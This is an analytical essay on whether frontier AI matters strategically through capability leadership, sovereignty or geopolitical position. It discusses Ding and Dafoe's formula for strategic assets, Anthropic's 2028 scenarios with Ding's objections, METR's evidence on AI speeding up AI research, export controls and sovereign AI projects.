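# What makes frontier AI strategically important: capability, sovereignty or geopolitical position

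## What makes a technology strategic, and three answers for AI

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A handful of companies make them, nearly all in the United States or China. Späth (2026) found one exception, the French firm Mistral, in *The Great AI Game*, an analysis for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs. Governments already treat these models as a source of national power. In February 2026, American military planners used a system that ran partly on Claude, a model from the American company Anthropic, to help select more than 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours.

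It is much less clear what a country should want from the technology. Some put capability leadership first and want the best model in the world, usually judged by scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models. Others would rather have full control over a weaker model. They care about AI sovereignty, meaning a country's ability to decide how others build, run and govern the AI it relies on, and to keep that AI running if they object. A third group cares most about geopolitical position, which is a country's place among suppliers, customers, allies and rivals, and the leverage or exposure that comes with it. They would choose to control a supply that rivals' AI industries cannot do without. A fourth group thinks the choice is badly framed. They put adoption first, meaning the spread of AI into everyday use across an economy, a government or an army, and think it matters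 less who made the model.

### The layers AI depends on

A chatbot needs minerals, energy, chips, a data centre, data, a trained model and an application. Analysts call these layers the AI stack, and a few suppliers dominate several of them. Chinese plants refine about 90% of the world's rare earths, which go into chips and other electronics. The Dutch company ASML supplies almost all the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes an estimated 92% of the most advanced chips. Data centres full of those chips provide compute, the processing power used to train and run models. The United States has roughly three quarters of the world's AI compute, according to Späth's figures, compared with 15% for China and 5% for the European Union.

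Sources differ on how many layers AI has. *The Illusion of AI Sovereignty*, a 2026 commentary, borrows a "five-layer cake" from Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia. *Programmable Sovereignty* (García-Herrero and Dutta, 2026) uses eleven layers, and *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) uses fourteen, divided into 137 elements. The number of layers affects how self-sufficient a country appears. A country with its own power stations, data centres and models looks nearly self-sufficient on a short list, but a longer list shows that it relies on foreign packaging plants and networking hardware.

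A chokepoint is a supply that few actors control and others cannot quickly replace. Market share is a poor guide to how much power a chokepoint gives the actors who control it. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) adds the cost of switching, the stocks that customers hold, the time they need to approve a substitute, and the time it takes to build new capacity. A firm with 90% of a market has little power over a customer with two years' supply in a warehouse and another factory under construction.

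Some developers keep a model's trained parameters, or weights, to themselves and sell access over the internet, while others publish the weights. Anyone with enough compute can download such an open-weight model and run it without the developer's help or consent. Developers can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation, and get close to its abilities at a fraction of the cost.

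Governments use export controls to restrict the goods, software or services that firms may supply to foreigners. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how American controls expanded from hardware to AI models. In October 2022 the United States tightened its limits on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have covered the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration rescinded it that May, before its main obligations took effect. In June 2026 Washington extended the controls to running models by ordering Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models.

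### A formula for "strategic"

Officials call a great many things strategic, often because the word brings money and attention. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, set out to give it a stricter meaning. In their theory an asset is strategic to the extent that it deserves attention from the highest levels of the state, and that depends on three factors:

strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

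Importance is the asset's economic or military usefulness. In economics, an externality is an effect on other people that a decision-maker doesn't consider. In this formula, it covers the gap between what firms and individual military services would do with the asset if left alone and what would be best for the country. Bread is important, but its externality is low because bakers produce enough of it without government intervention. Nationalization is the degree to which the asset's wider effects stay with a country and its allies and do not spill over to rivals. The term does not refer to state ownership here.

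Ding and Dafoe multiply the three factors because each is necessary, so high scores on two cannot make up for a score near zero on the third. Machine guns score low despite their obvious military value because an army that wants them will buy them without prompting from the head of government. Basic science scores low because its findings soon reach everyone, including rivals, even though firms underfund it and there is a real case for public money.

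An example with invented scores out of ten shows why it matters that the three factors are multiplied. Suppose a piece of software runs a country's hospitals, power grid and air defences. It scores 9 for importance and 8 for externality, but only 1 for nationalization because rivals can copy it within months. Its strategic level is 9 × 8 × 1 = 72. A machine tool that rivals would need decades to reproduce scores 5 for importance, 6 for externality and 7 for nationalization, so its level is 210. If the scores were added instead, both would total 18. Now suppose the software does not improve but becomes harder to copy, so that rivals need several years. Its nationalization score rises to 4 and its level to 288, well above the machine tool's.

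Much of the dispute over frontier models is about how long a lead lasts. Distillation and open-weight releases shorten it, while secrecy, export controls and scarce compute lengthen it. Two people can agree on how useful the models are but disagree about whether a government should strain to have the best one, because one thinks a lead lasts years and the other thinks it lasts weeks.

Nobody knows how to score an externality out of ten, so the formula works better as a checklist than as a measurement. A low total means only that a government gains little over its rivals by making the technology a national priority. The country may still need the technology, as it needs the software that runs the hospitals in the example.

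### Three ways to be strategic

Ding and Dafoe then distinguish three kinds of externality, which they call strategic logics.

Their example of the cumulative logic is the aircraft engine. Making a good one takes enormous capital and know-how that engineers build up over generations of earlier engines, so newcomers struggle to enter and established firms are hard to dislodge. Where this logic holds, an early lead tends to reinforce itself. A company deciding whether to try will consider its own likely losses but not what the country loses by having no engine maker, so the market may invest too little.

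Railways and electricity follow the infrastructure logic. A railway company collects fares and freight charges, but it cannot collect most of what farms, factories and armies gain from cheaper transport. The benefits of both technologies spread through the whole economy and stay largely within the country, because tracks, power lines and the people who know how to use them do not move abroad easily.

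The dependency logic concerns supplies that a hostile power could cut off. Before the First World War, Germany imported nitrates from Chile for fertiliser and explosives. This made business sense for each importer, and none had reason to pay for protection against a wartime cutoff. When the British blockade stopped the shipments, Germany had to expand synthetic production quickly. The loss of Chilean nitrates did not end the war early, partly because this substitute existed.

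An asset can follow more than one logic, and Ding and Dafoe find all three in both oil and semiconductors. In *Digital oil*, Russell and McGravey (2025) argue that oil is a better comparison for AI and chips than the more familiar one with nuclear technology, partly because private companies dominate and supply chains are fragile.

The logics also help sort current arguments about AI, though Ding and Dafoe don't match them up this way. The case for capability leadership relies mainly on the cumulative logic, since the leading firm's revenue pays for its next round of compute and its best model helps build the one after. The case for adoption relies on the infrastructure logic, with AI in the place of electricity. Sovereignty and geopolitical position both belong to the dependency logic, sovereignty as the concern of a buyer who fears losing supply and position as the advantage of a seller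 who could withhold it. The fit is imperfect, since ASML's hold over lithography, for instance, is a matter of position but lasts because its machines are about as hard to imitate as an aircraft engine.

When Ding and Dafoe applied their own scheme to AI, they judged the infrastructure logic the most central and thought dependency was drawing too much attention. Ding later developed a fuller theory of national power based on adoption. But the two first posted their paper in January 2020, before today's language models existed and before foreign companies and ministries had built daily work around them, so a supplier had far less to take away. The date matters little for their verdict on infrastructure but might matter for their verdict on dependency, and the June 2026 order is a good reason to reexamine that one.

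### Control at home and standing abroad

Writers on AI often conflate sovereignty with geopolitical position because both involve dependence. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) defines sovereignty as the extent to which a nation independently controls its AI technologies. It proposes measuring this by dividing the number of frontier models a country controls itself by the number available to it. A country that rented every model it used could be very capable in AI and still score zero.

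How much control sovereignty requires is disputed. Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026) separates "harder" definitions, which require every part of the stack to be domestic, from "softer" ones, which require a government to keep some control and regulatory leverage over its dependencies. It argues that the hard version is out of reach for most countries and warns that the soft one can give a false sense of security, because the vendor still has more bargaining power. It proposes that a state is sovereign if it can choose its dependencies and rearrange them when it needs to. Woodward and Rogoyski ask which capabilities a state controls, at which layer and at what cost, rather than treating sovereignty as a single condition. Their approach seems more useful, if only because its answers can be checked.

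Position is how a state stands towards others, and a state can have a lot of sovereignty with a weak position, or the reverse. A small country that runs an open-weight model on its own machines, with its own engineers, has a fair amount of control but no leverage, because nobody abroad would be affected if it stopped. Taiwan is closer to the opposite case. García-Herrero and Dutta rated seven economies on eleven layers of production and seven levers of governance, such as the capacity to test models or to set terms for entering a market. They gave Taiwan their top rating for chip fabrication, which the whole world needs, and their lowest on every governance lever. The European Union was almost the reverse, leading on five of the seven levers but rating in the bottom two tiers on nine of the eleven layers. These are qualitative judgements on a four-step scale. García-Herrero and Dutta would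 also count Taiwan's factories as a form of sovereignty, but the contrast holds whichever way the term is used.

A government may not be able to use a chokepoint even when it is on the country's own soil. The European Union's one top rating for production is in lithography, and it depends almost entirely on ASML. But ASML's machines contain American components, and Späth describes how Washington has threatened to cut off those parts to press the Netherlands into refusing export licences for China. Liu and Turobov find a similar gap between owning an activity and hosting it. Companies with headquarters in Switzerland hold nine recorded positions in the AI supply chain, yet only one is on Swiss territory. Vietnam hosts four, and its own firms hold one. Neither owning an activity nor hosting it is enough to show that the government controls it.

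Japan has made the distinction official policy. METI, its ministry of economy, trade and industry, pursues both "strategic autonomy", avoiding excessive dependence on other countries for essential goods and technologies, and "strategic indispensability", expanding the areas in which other countries' industries need Japan. Indispensability does not guarantee autonomy. South Korea's memory-chip makers, for example, are indispensable to AI companies everywhere but depend on imported machinery and chemicals.

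### Whose question it is

An answer that suits the United States may not suit Poland. Späth argues that there are two contests. The United States and China compete for the frontier, and for either, coming second is a loss that compounds over time. Everyone else competes over the terms of their dependence and over how well they use what they can get. García-Herrero and Dutta make the same division in what they call the "N-2 problem", in which only two of the world's N states can try to control the whole stack and the rest depend on one or both. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) offers hope to middle powers, states with real economic and political weight that cannot match those two in AI, that they can together preserve a freedom of action that none could keep alone.

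The two leading countries also face different problems. The United States has most of the compute but relies on chip factories in Taiwan and chipmaking machines from the Netherlands. China refines the minerals but cannot buy the best of those machines. An American official might reasonably worry most about how long the lead will last, and a Chinese official about where the next generation of chips will come from.

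Späth thinks other states can get most of what they want from AI, including battlefield targeting, logistics and industrial automation, without developing a frontier model, because open-weight models have kept catching up with closed ones. Späth grants that this may not continue. Woodward and Rogoyski are more worried because they expect access to frontier models to become part of national cyber defence. If they are right, each new release will put a country in more danger if its attackers have the best models and its defenders do not.

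## The case for capability leadership

People who put capability leadership first also fear that cyber attackers will get the best models before defenders do. Their broader argument is that AI will become so useful to armies, laboratories and spies, and improve so quickly, that the country with the best models during a few critical years could dictate terms to the others.

The best-known early version of the argument is *Situational Awareness*, an essay series that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. Aschenbrenner thought AI might be able to do an AI researcher's job by 2027 and then make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. He argued that such systems could give a state an overwhelming military advantage, so the United States needed a healthy lead over China, partly to leave time for safety work.

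*A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who wrote in January 2025 that the world would be "bipolar" if China could get millions of advanced chips. The United States and China would both have extremely powerful AI, he argued, and China might pull ahead by turning more of its talent and industry to military uses. If China could not get the chips, the world would be "unipolar", at least for a while.

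The Trump administration's AI Action Plan made global dominance in AI an official aim in July 2025. The plan has three parts: faster innovation at home, more data centres and power stations, and diplomacy that spreads American technology among allies while keeping sensitive parts of it from rivals. Its reasoning differs a little from Amodei's. The administration expects the country with the largest AI ecosystem to set the world's standards, so exports of American chips, models and applications are central to the plan.

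### Anthropic's two scenarios

Anthropic's essay *2028* (May 2026) makes the fullest case for capability leadership. It describes two scenarios for 2028, by which time Anthropic expects "transformative" AI, comparable to a country of geniuses in a data centre.

In the first version, the United States has closed the gaps in its controls. In 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's, and the lead is growing. American AI runs much of the world economy, while Chinese AI firms sell mainly to a small group of autocracies. The United States has enough leverage to bring China into talks on AI safety.

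In the second scenario, Washington has left gaps in its controls or loosened them. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and Beijing compensates by adopting them faster in its economy and armed forces. Huawei and Alibaba run data centres around the world, above all in poorer countries, and sell AI that is cheaper and good enough. Chinese hackers have got further into the infrastructure of the United States and most other countries.

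Anthropic asks the government to do three things to bring about the first version. The first is to stop chip smuggling, Chinese use of restricted chips in foreign data centres, and leaks in the controls on chipmaking equipment. The second is to deter distillation, for instance with a law that makes clear when it is illegal. The third is to promote exports of American AI.

Anthropic thinks a long lead is possible because of America's advantage in compute. It cites one analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, and another in which tighter controls leave America with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. But in May Anthropic put the American lead in models at only "several months" or more, which is surprisingly small given the advantage in chips. It explains that Chinese labs make up the shortfall with smuggled chips, rented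 foreign chips and distillation. Anthropic is therefore betting that the lead is small because of these leaks and will grow once the United States stops them. If Chinese labs keep up mainly through their own talent, which Anthropic calls world-class, stopping the leaks would widen the lead much less.

Anthropic names four fronts of competition: the intelligence of models, adoption at home, distribution abroad, and political stability during the economic upheaval. It ranks intelligence first because better models drive adoption and sales. But it concedes that China could make up for less intelligent models by adopting AI faster and selling it more cheaply, so its disagreement with people who put adoption first is partly a matter of degree.

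### From the best model to the best terms

The first of the argument's four steps is that the best models bring military, cyber and economic advantages. Anthropic's main example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and combine software flaws by itself. The company gave it to selected partners in April 2026, and the makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese state could have used it against American infrastructure. Anthropic also expects frontier models to speed up research in chips, biotechnology and materials, so that a lead in AI becomes a lead in other technologies.

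The best models help to build their successors. Labs with more compute can run more experiments and discover better algorithms, and as models take over more of the research, each generation speeds up the next. A lead can therefore grow. A large lead also attracts allies, customers and scientists, who enlarge it further, so whoever leads at the decisive time sets the rules.

In the last step, Anthropic describes an ongoing contest, not a race with a finish line, yet it also warns that the chance to lock in a lead may soon pass. These claims are in tension, but both can be true if a lead won in the next few years would be unusually hard to reverse. That difficulty would come from compounding, so most of the argument depends on the third step.

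In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks what a country should lead in. One country might have the best model for mathematics while the other has more AI at work in its factories, and the best model in September may be second best in October. Bauschard argues that a lead matters when it changes what one side can do to the other. For example, China would have such a lead if it could break into American weapons systems and the United States could neither detect the attack nor recover from it.

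### How a lead compounds

Suppose the leader is 6 months ahead, counting in months of progress at the pace both sides have kept so far. AI then doubles the leader's pace while the follower keeps to the old one. Over the next year the leader makes 24 months of progress and the follower makes 12, so the gap grows to 6 + 24 − 12 = 18 months. More generally:

gap after t months = starting gap + (leader's pace − follower's pace) × t

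If copying through distillation and published research lets the follower advance as fast as the leader, the follower also makes 24 months of progress and the gap stays at 6 months.

An 18-month lead means the follower, at its old pace, would need 18 months to reach the leader's present level. Anthropic's target of 12 to 24 months seems to be a lead in this sense, since in its scenario China doesn't match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Analysts more often measure the lag, which is how long ago the leading model scored what the follower's best model scores now. In the example, the lag after a year is only 9 months, half the 18-month lead, because the leader has been improving so fast.

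The formula depends on the difference between the two paces. Proof that AI has doubled an American company's speed would not be enough, because Chinese labs can also use AI for research, and Anthropic itself complains that they use American models to do so. If AI doubles both paces, the gap stays at what was 6 months of progress at the old pace, and the follower can cover it in 3 months.

The difference in pace also has to last. If the follower gets the same boost a year later, the gap stops growing at 18 months of progress, measured at the original pace. The follower, now moving twice as fast, can cover that in 9 months.

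Finally, the case for capability leadership requires that models be difficult to copy. A company can protect a model from distillation by letting only its own researchers use it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an observer who notes that AI companies already have internal models more powerful than the ones they release. A company's lead could then compound internally, but customers, hospitals and soldiers would have to wait for the benefits.

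### Evidence that AI speeds up AI research

The best evidence comes from METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models at well-specified tasks around twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. For the assessment, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent August 12 to October 29, 2026 studying Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewing about fifteen employees.

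The published estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

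These differences greatly affect how a lead compounds. If the leader's pace rises to 1.4 times its old pace, the 6-month gap in the example grows to about 11 months after a year. If it rises to 3 times, a figure that would not surprise METR, the gap grows to 30 months.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was more confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, and that it saw no obvious bottleneck ahead. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the evidence "could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently takes copying seriously.

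In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimates how much AI would have to multiply researchers' work to double the pace of overall progress. A model's capability depends on how much compute goes into training it and how well the algorithms use that compute. If compute grows no faster than before, the algorithms must improve more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast, for the overall pace to double. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, so AI has to multiply their work by an even larger factor. Cotra puts that factor at roughly 4 to 9, then raises it to about 10 because the easiest ideas get used up sooner. Anthropic's staff informally put it at 12.

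The last adjustment affects how long a lead can keep growing. If good ideas become harder to find, AI has to help researchers more every year to maintain the doubled pace. Better models may well provide that help, and Cotra thinks progress could then speed up much further. If they don't, progress will slow.

Anthropic's speed-up may have come from training models to reason at length, rather than from AI helping with research. A reply to METR's report in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) points out that OpenAI's rate of progress on the same kind of index doubled in 2024, when OpenAI introduced such models and before AI agents were good enough to help much with research. Anthropic had no such jump until late 2025, so it may have got the same benefit a year later. METR thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, though it gives AI most of the credit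 for the current pace. If nostalgebraist's explanation is right, each lab gets this doubling only once, and labs behind the leader can get it too.

In November 2026, OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss. This measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, once it has finished the first stage of training, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines the figures for 13 models, all tested on code from OpenAI's own codebase. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

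That doesn't mean OpenAI's models are improving seven times as fast. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that loss also differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Since loss missed most of the progress of those years, it could easily exaggerate the progress of 2026.

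Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader capability indices show no break matching the one in OpenAI's loss. To explain the difference, METR hypothesizes that models vary in how much they gain from producing longer outputs. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also from METR, finds that the abilities most useful for AI research become harder to measure as they improve.

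It is also unclear whether AI caused the fall in loss. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of human research all at once. This explanation fits the timing and would mean that the steep fall came from OpenAI catching up.

AI probably speeds up research at the leading American labs, and METR's assessment is the strongest evidence for this. But METR compared Anthropic with its own past, and OpenAI's record covers only OpenAI. Neither measured how fast Chinese labs are moving, so they can't show that the gap between the United States and China is growing.

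### Ding's objections

Jeffrey Ding, co-author of the formula for strategic assets, answered Anthropic's essay in his ChinAI newsletter. The issue, *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, compares the essay to religious dogma and questions seven of its assumptions.

Ding's main complaint is that the decisive date keeps moving. In January 2025 Amodei expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" in 2026 or 2027. *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025), a Wall Street Journal opinion piece from the same month, predicted that by 2027 AI would probably outdo Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering. A year later, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast coming changes*, Amodei thought world-transforming AI could be two years away. In May 2026 Anthropic's date was 2028. Ding has worked on AI governance since 2017 and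 has heard "two years away" the whole time.

The date by which AI transforms national power matters because the drawbacks of Anthropic's policies grow over time. Export controls encourage China to develop its own advanced chips and push suppliers to reorganise in ways that weaken future controls. Those drawbacks may be worth accepting if the change comes by 2028, but if it takes ten years or more, China could have its own chips before the benefits of the lead arrive.

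The best reply to Ding's piece is a reader's comment that it barely considers the possibility of AI improving itself. Evidence since May has strengthened that reply, including METR's November assessment and Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. The January 2025 forecast also runs to the end of 2027, so it is too early to call it wrong. Ding's history of missed deadlines is a good reason to distrust any exact year, but it is a weaker reason than it was in May to assume that the wait will be long.

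Ding also argues that the wait will be long because new technologies spread slowly, and faster research does less to answer this argument. Anthropic thinks a government could field a new military capability in "weeks, not years", but Ding studied more than ten general-purpose technologies and found that they took much longer to spread. Electricity took decades to change armed forces, mostly through communications, transport and logistics, and less through spectacular weapons. Even at OpenAI, a three-person team that had AI write all its code spent every Friday for a time cleaning up that code.

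Anthropic's case is strongest for uses that require few people to change how they work. A small group of specialists can use a model to search for software flaws, and an AI company can give a new model to its own researchers the day it is ready. Supplying an army or running a hospital involves far more people and equipment, so Ding's timescale seems more likely there.

Ding also doubts that China would put equally good models to better use than the United States. Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate, and Ding finds that China lags well behind in sharing technology, facilities and staff between its military and civilian industries. Anthropic could answer that Beijing's "AI+" programme aims to fix this weakness, but the programme may not succeed. If Ding is right, the United States would be safer at parity than the second scenario suggests.

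Ding sees a false dichotomy both in the choice between only two scenarios and in the idea of a wholly American and a wholly Chinese stack. The American company Perplexity, for example, offers its subscribers a model from the Chinese firm Moonshot. Anthropic presents its scenarios as illustrations, so they needn't cover everything, but they omit some serious dangers. Bauschard cites a warning that if Beijing believed American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the lead became durable. That danger would be greatest on the way to the outcome Anthropic prefers.

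Ding is more tentative on the remaining points. Ding grants "some validity" to the claim that the Chinese state would get early access to a model like Mythos, since Chinese rules require some companies to report software flaws. It is unclear, however, whether those rules cover AI labs. Ding also warns that Anthropic's broad language about distillation could hurt American developers, and notes that the company paid $1.5 billion to settle a case about pirated books. Neither of these last two points shows that Chinese labs could keep up without distillation.

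Anthropic also argues that a close race tempts companies to release models before testing them properly. Ding isn't convinced that a large American lead would be safer and expects tighter chip controls to undermine cooperation with China. Amodei's September essay gives a fuller answer than the one from May. It asks companies to slow the improvement of their models, on the condition, Bauschard reports, that democracies slow down by no more than their lead over China. A lead would then allow time for safety work, but using that time would shrink the lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) still wanted to maintain export controls while seeking agreement with China on safety.

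### Anthropic's commercial interest

All of Anthropic's proposals would help its business. Chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors, action against distillation protects its models from cheap imitation, and export promotion brings it customers. In November the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) described the offering as possibly the largest ever. The company was also boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026).

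The company and the government are also not independent sources. In March 2025, Anthropic asked for tighter chip controls in its advice to the White House on what became the AI Action Plan (Jones, 2025, *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*). Ding points out that several former Biden administration officials who shaped AI policy now work for Anthropic, and suspects that this is one reason its essay met so little criticism.

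A company in this position has a motive to exaggerate how fast AI is advancing, but Anthropic seems, if anything, to have been slow to report its own acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. The conflict of interest is more troubling for the claim that Chinese labs stay close mainly through smuggling and distillation. Anthropic's hopes for a longer lead depend on that claim, and much of the evidence about distillation is in the account records of Anthropic and its American competitors.

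## The case for sovereignty

A country that buys access to AI from Anthropic or OpenAI benefits from the American lead only as long as those companies and the American government allow it. People who put sovereignty first think this dependence matters more than how good the models are. They argue that a country can't count a model as part of its own power if another state can switch it off, inspect what passes through it or change its price.

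In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide, which showed that the United States could switch models off. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that companies' backup plans had not covered this risk. Such plans assume that the supplier will fix whatever has broken, but nothing is broken when a supplier withdraws a model to obey its own government.

A state that relies on foreign AI risks being watched as well as cut off. Woodward and Rogoyski draw on the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who studied how states exploit the hubs of global networks such as financial messaging. A state that controls a hub can cut others off, or leave them connected and watch the traffic. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a joint report from the think tanks Brookings and CEPS, gives the example of an army that analyses its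 data on a foreign company's cloud. The army has reason to worry about leaks even if the service never stops.

AI companies have borrowed far more than they earn, so countries that rely on foreign AI may face higher prices, and some suppliers may fail. A supplier's government can also attach conditions, such as limits on working with Chinese technology firms. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United Arab Emirates accepted such conditions from the United States.

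Being an ally doesn't remove these worries. For years the United States deliberately degraded the GPS signal that civilians received. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States. Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou. Woodward and Rogoyski think promises about AI are even harder to believe, because the models belong to private companies that also answer to shareholders and creditors.

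GPS is a good precedent for why countries want their own AI, but not for whether they can afford it. The three alternatives to GPS together cost tens of billions of dollars, while a single one-gigawatt AI data centre costs nearly $40 billion, and its chips lose value quickly as better ones appear.

Governments are pursuing sovereignty anyway. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps an index of sovereign AI projects. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* limits the index to projects with government backing, an explicit link to national strategic interests and substantial public investment in domestic compute, models or data. The index had one project in January 2023. By the middle of 2026 it had 184, in 67 countries, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). In February, four months before the order to Anthropic, CNAS (2026)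 already attributed much of this activity to fear that the US government would change the rules or use other countries' dependence against them.

### What a country has to control

Chatham House, a think tank in London, defines sovereign AI as a country's ability to influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its national interests. This definition is so broad that almost every country has some degree of sovereign AI. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) uses a stricter definition, in which a state must be able to govern its important AI systems under its own law and have enough practical control over data, compute, safety measures and model adaptation. It distinguishes this from data sovereignty, which concerns legal authority over data, and from cloud sovereignty, which concerns where a service runs and who can access it. For example, a country could store all its medical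 records domestically and still have no control over the AI model that processes them.

*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) distinguishes legal sovereignty, which comes from jurisdiction and ownership, from operational sovereignty, which depends on whether a country's own people can see what a system is doing, decide what to change and then change it. The two can be held by different parties, as in the UAE's 2024 deal with Microsoft. According to Tanner and colleagues, the Emirati company G42 owns the physical infrastructure and Microsoft has operational control.

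Companies now sell sovereignty as a product. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes a market in "sovereignty-as-a-service", including sovereign clouds and sovereign language models, and cites a warning that such products can hide continued dependence on the United States. Chinese firms also sell sovereignty products. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Zhipu AI offers foreign governments a package of Chinese models and hardware that runs on their own premises. Calling this sovereignty is misleading, because the buyer still depends on China for repairs and new versions, but the buyer does gain some protection, because a machine in its own building is much harder to switch off than a service on the internet.

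### Producing AI and governing its use

In the academic literature, García-Herrero and Dutta find a split much like Stanford HAI's between supporters of "hard" and "soft" sovereignty, who rarely engage with each other. Hard sovereignty is a state's ability to build, own and reproduce AI systems. Soft sovereignty is its ability to shape how AI behaves through laws, standards and market access, whoever built the system. The European Union is the usual example of this. Companies around the world follow its privacy rules because that costs less than making a different product for every market.

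Only the United States and China can attempt the hard version of sovereignty. Every other country depends on those two, which García-Herrero and Dutta call the N-2 problem, after the "N-1" problem in economics, where all countries but one depend on that country's currency. They think dependence on AI is worse than dependence on the dollar because AI is part of the daily work of hospitals, courts and tax offices, because it is harder to replace, and because countries may have only a few years to build alternatives. The point about replacement is more convincing for chips and cloud services than for models, since a software developer can often send the same request to another company's model.

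Under soft sovereignty, the EU can set conditions for companies that want to sell AI in Europe, but it can't make them stay. None of its rules prevented the withdrawal in June.

García-Herrero and Dutta's two scorecards compare the United States, China, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and India. The production scorecard has eleven layers: minerals, energy, chipmaking equipment, chip fabrication, memory, chip design, compute, software, models, capital, and research and talent. The governance scorecard has seven levers:

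- writing rules directly into AI systems and public contracts
- deciding which models may handle which data
- testing models independently
- agreeing with other countries on how data crosses borders
- tracking and limiting failures
- pooling compute
- using market size to impose standards

The United States and China lead in production and also rate highly on most of the governance levers. The other five economies are rarely strong in both. Taiwan and the EU are the extreme cases, and India resembles the EU on a smaller scale. India rates low or fairly low on most production layers but gets the top rating for data agreements because it has a national system through which people consent to share their records. Ratings of five economies on a four-step scale are little evidence of a general pattern, but they do suggest that these particular economies could help one another.

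García-Herrero and Dutta propose "programmable sovereignty", which means governing AI through rules while keeping a small amount of shared compute in reserve, like a spare wheel. If a foreign supplier cut them off, the members could move critical work to their own machines. They would still depend on foreign AI but would have time to find another supplier or negotiate new terms.

Europe already has part of this. Its EuroHPC programme runs supercomputers in Finland, Italy and Germany under jointly negotiated rules. It also plans much larger "gigafactories" for AI, but Brookings doesn't expect the first to operate until about mid-2028.

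A spare computer is of little use without a model to run on it. If an American company withdrew its model, the weights would stay in America, so the members would also need their own model or an open-weight one, and staff who had practised switching to it. García-Herrero and Dutta acknowledge that once a member has enough compute at home, it has an incentive to stop sharing it while still benefiting from the group's bargaining power, but they leave that problem to future research.

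### Measuring power and sovereignty separately

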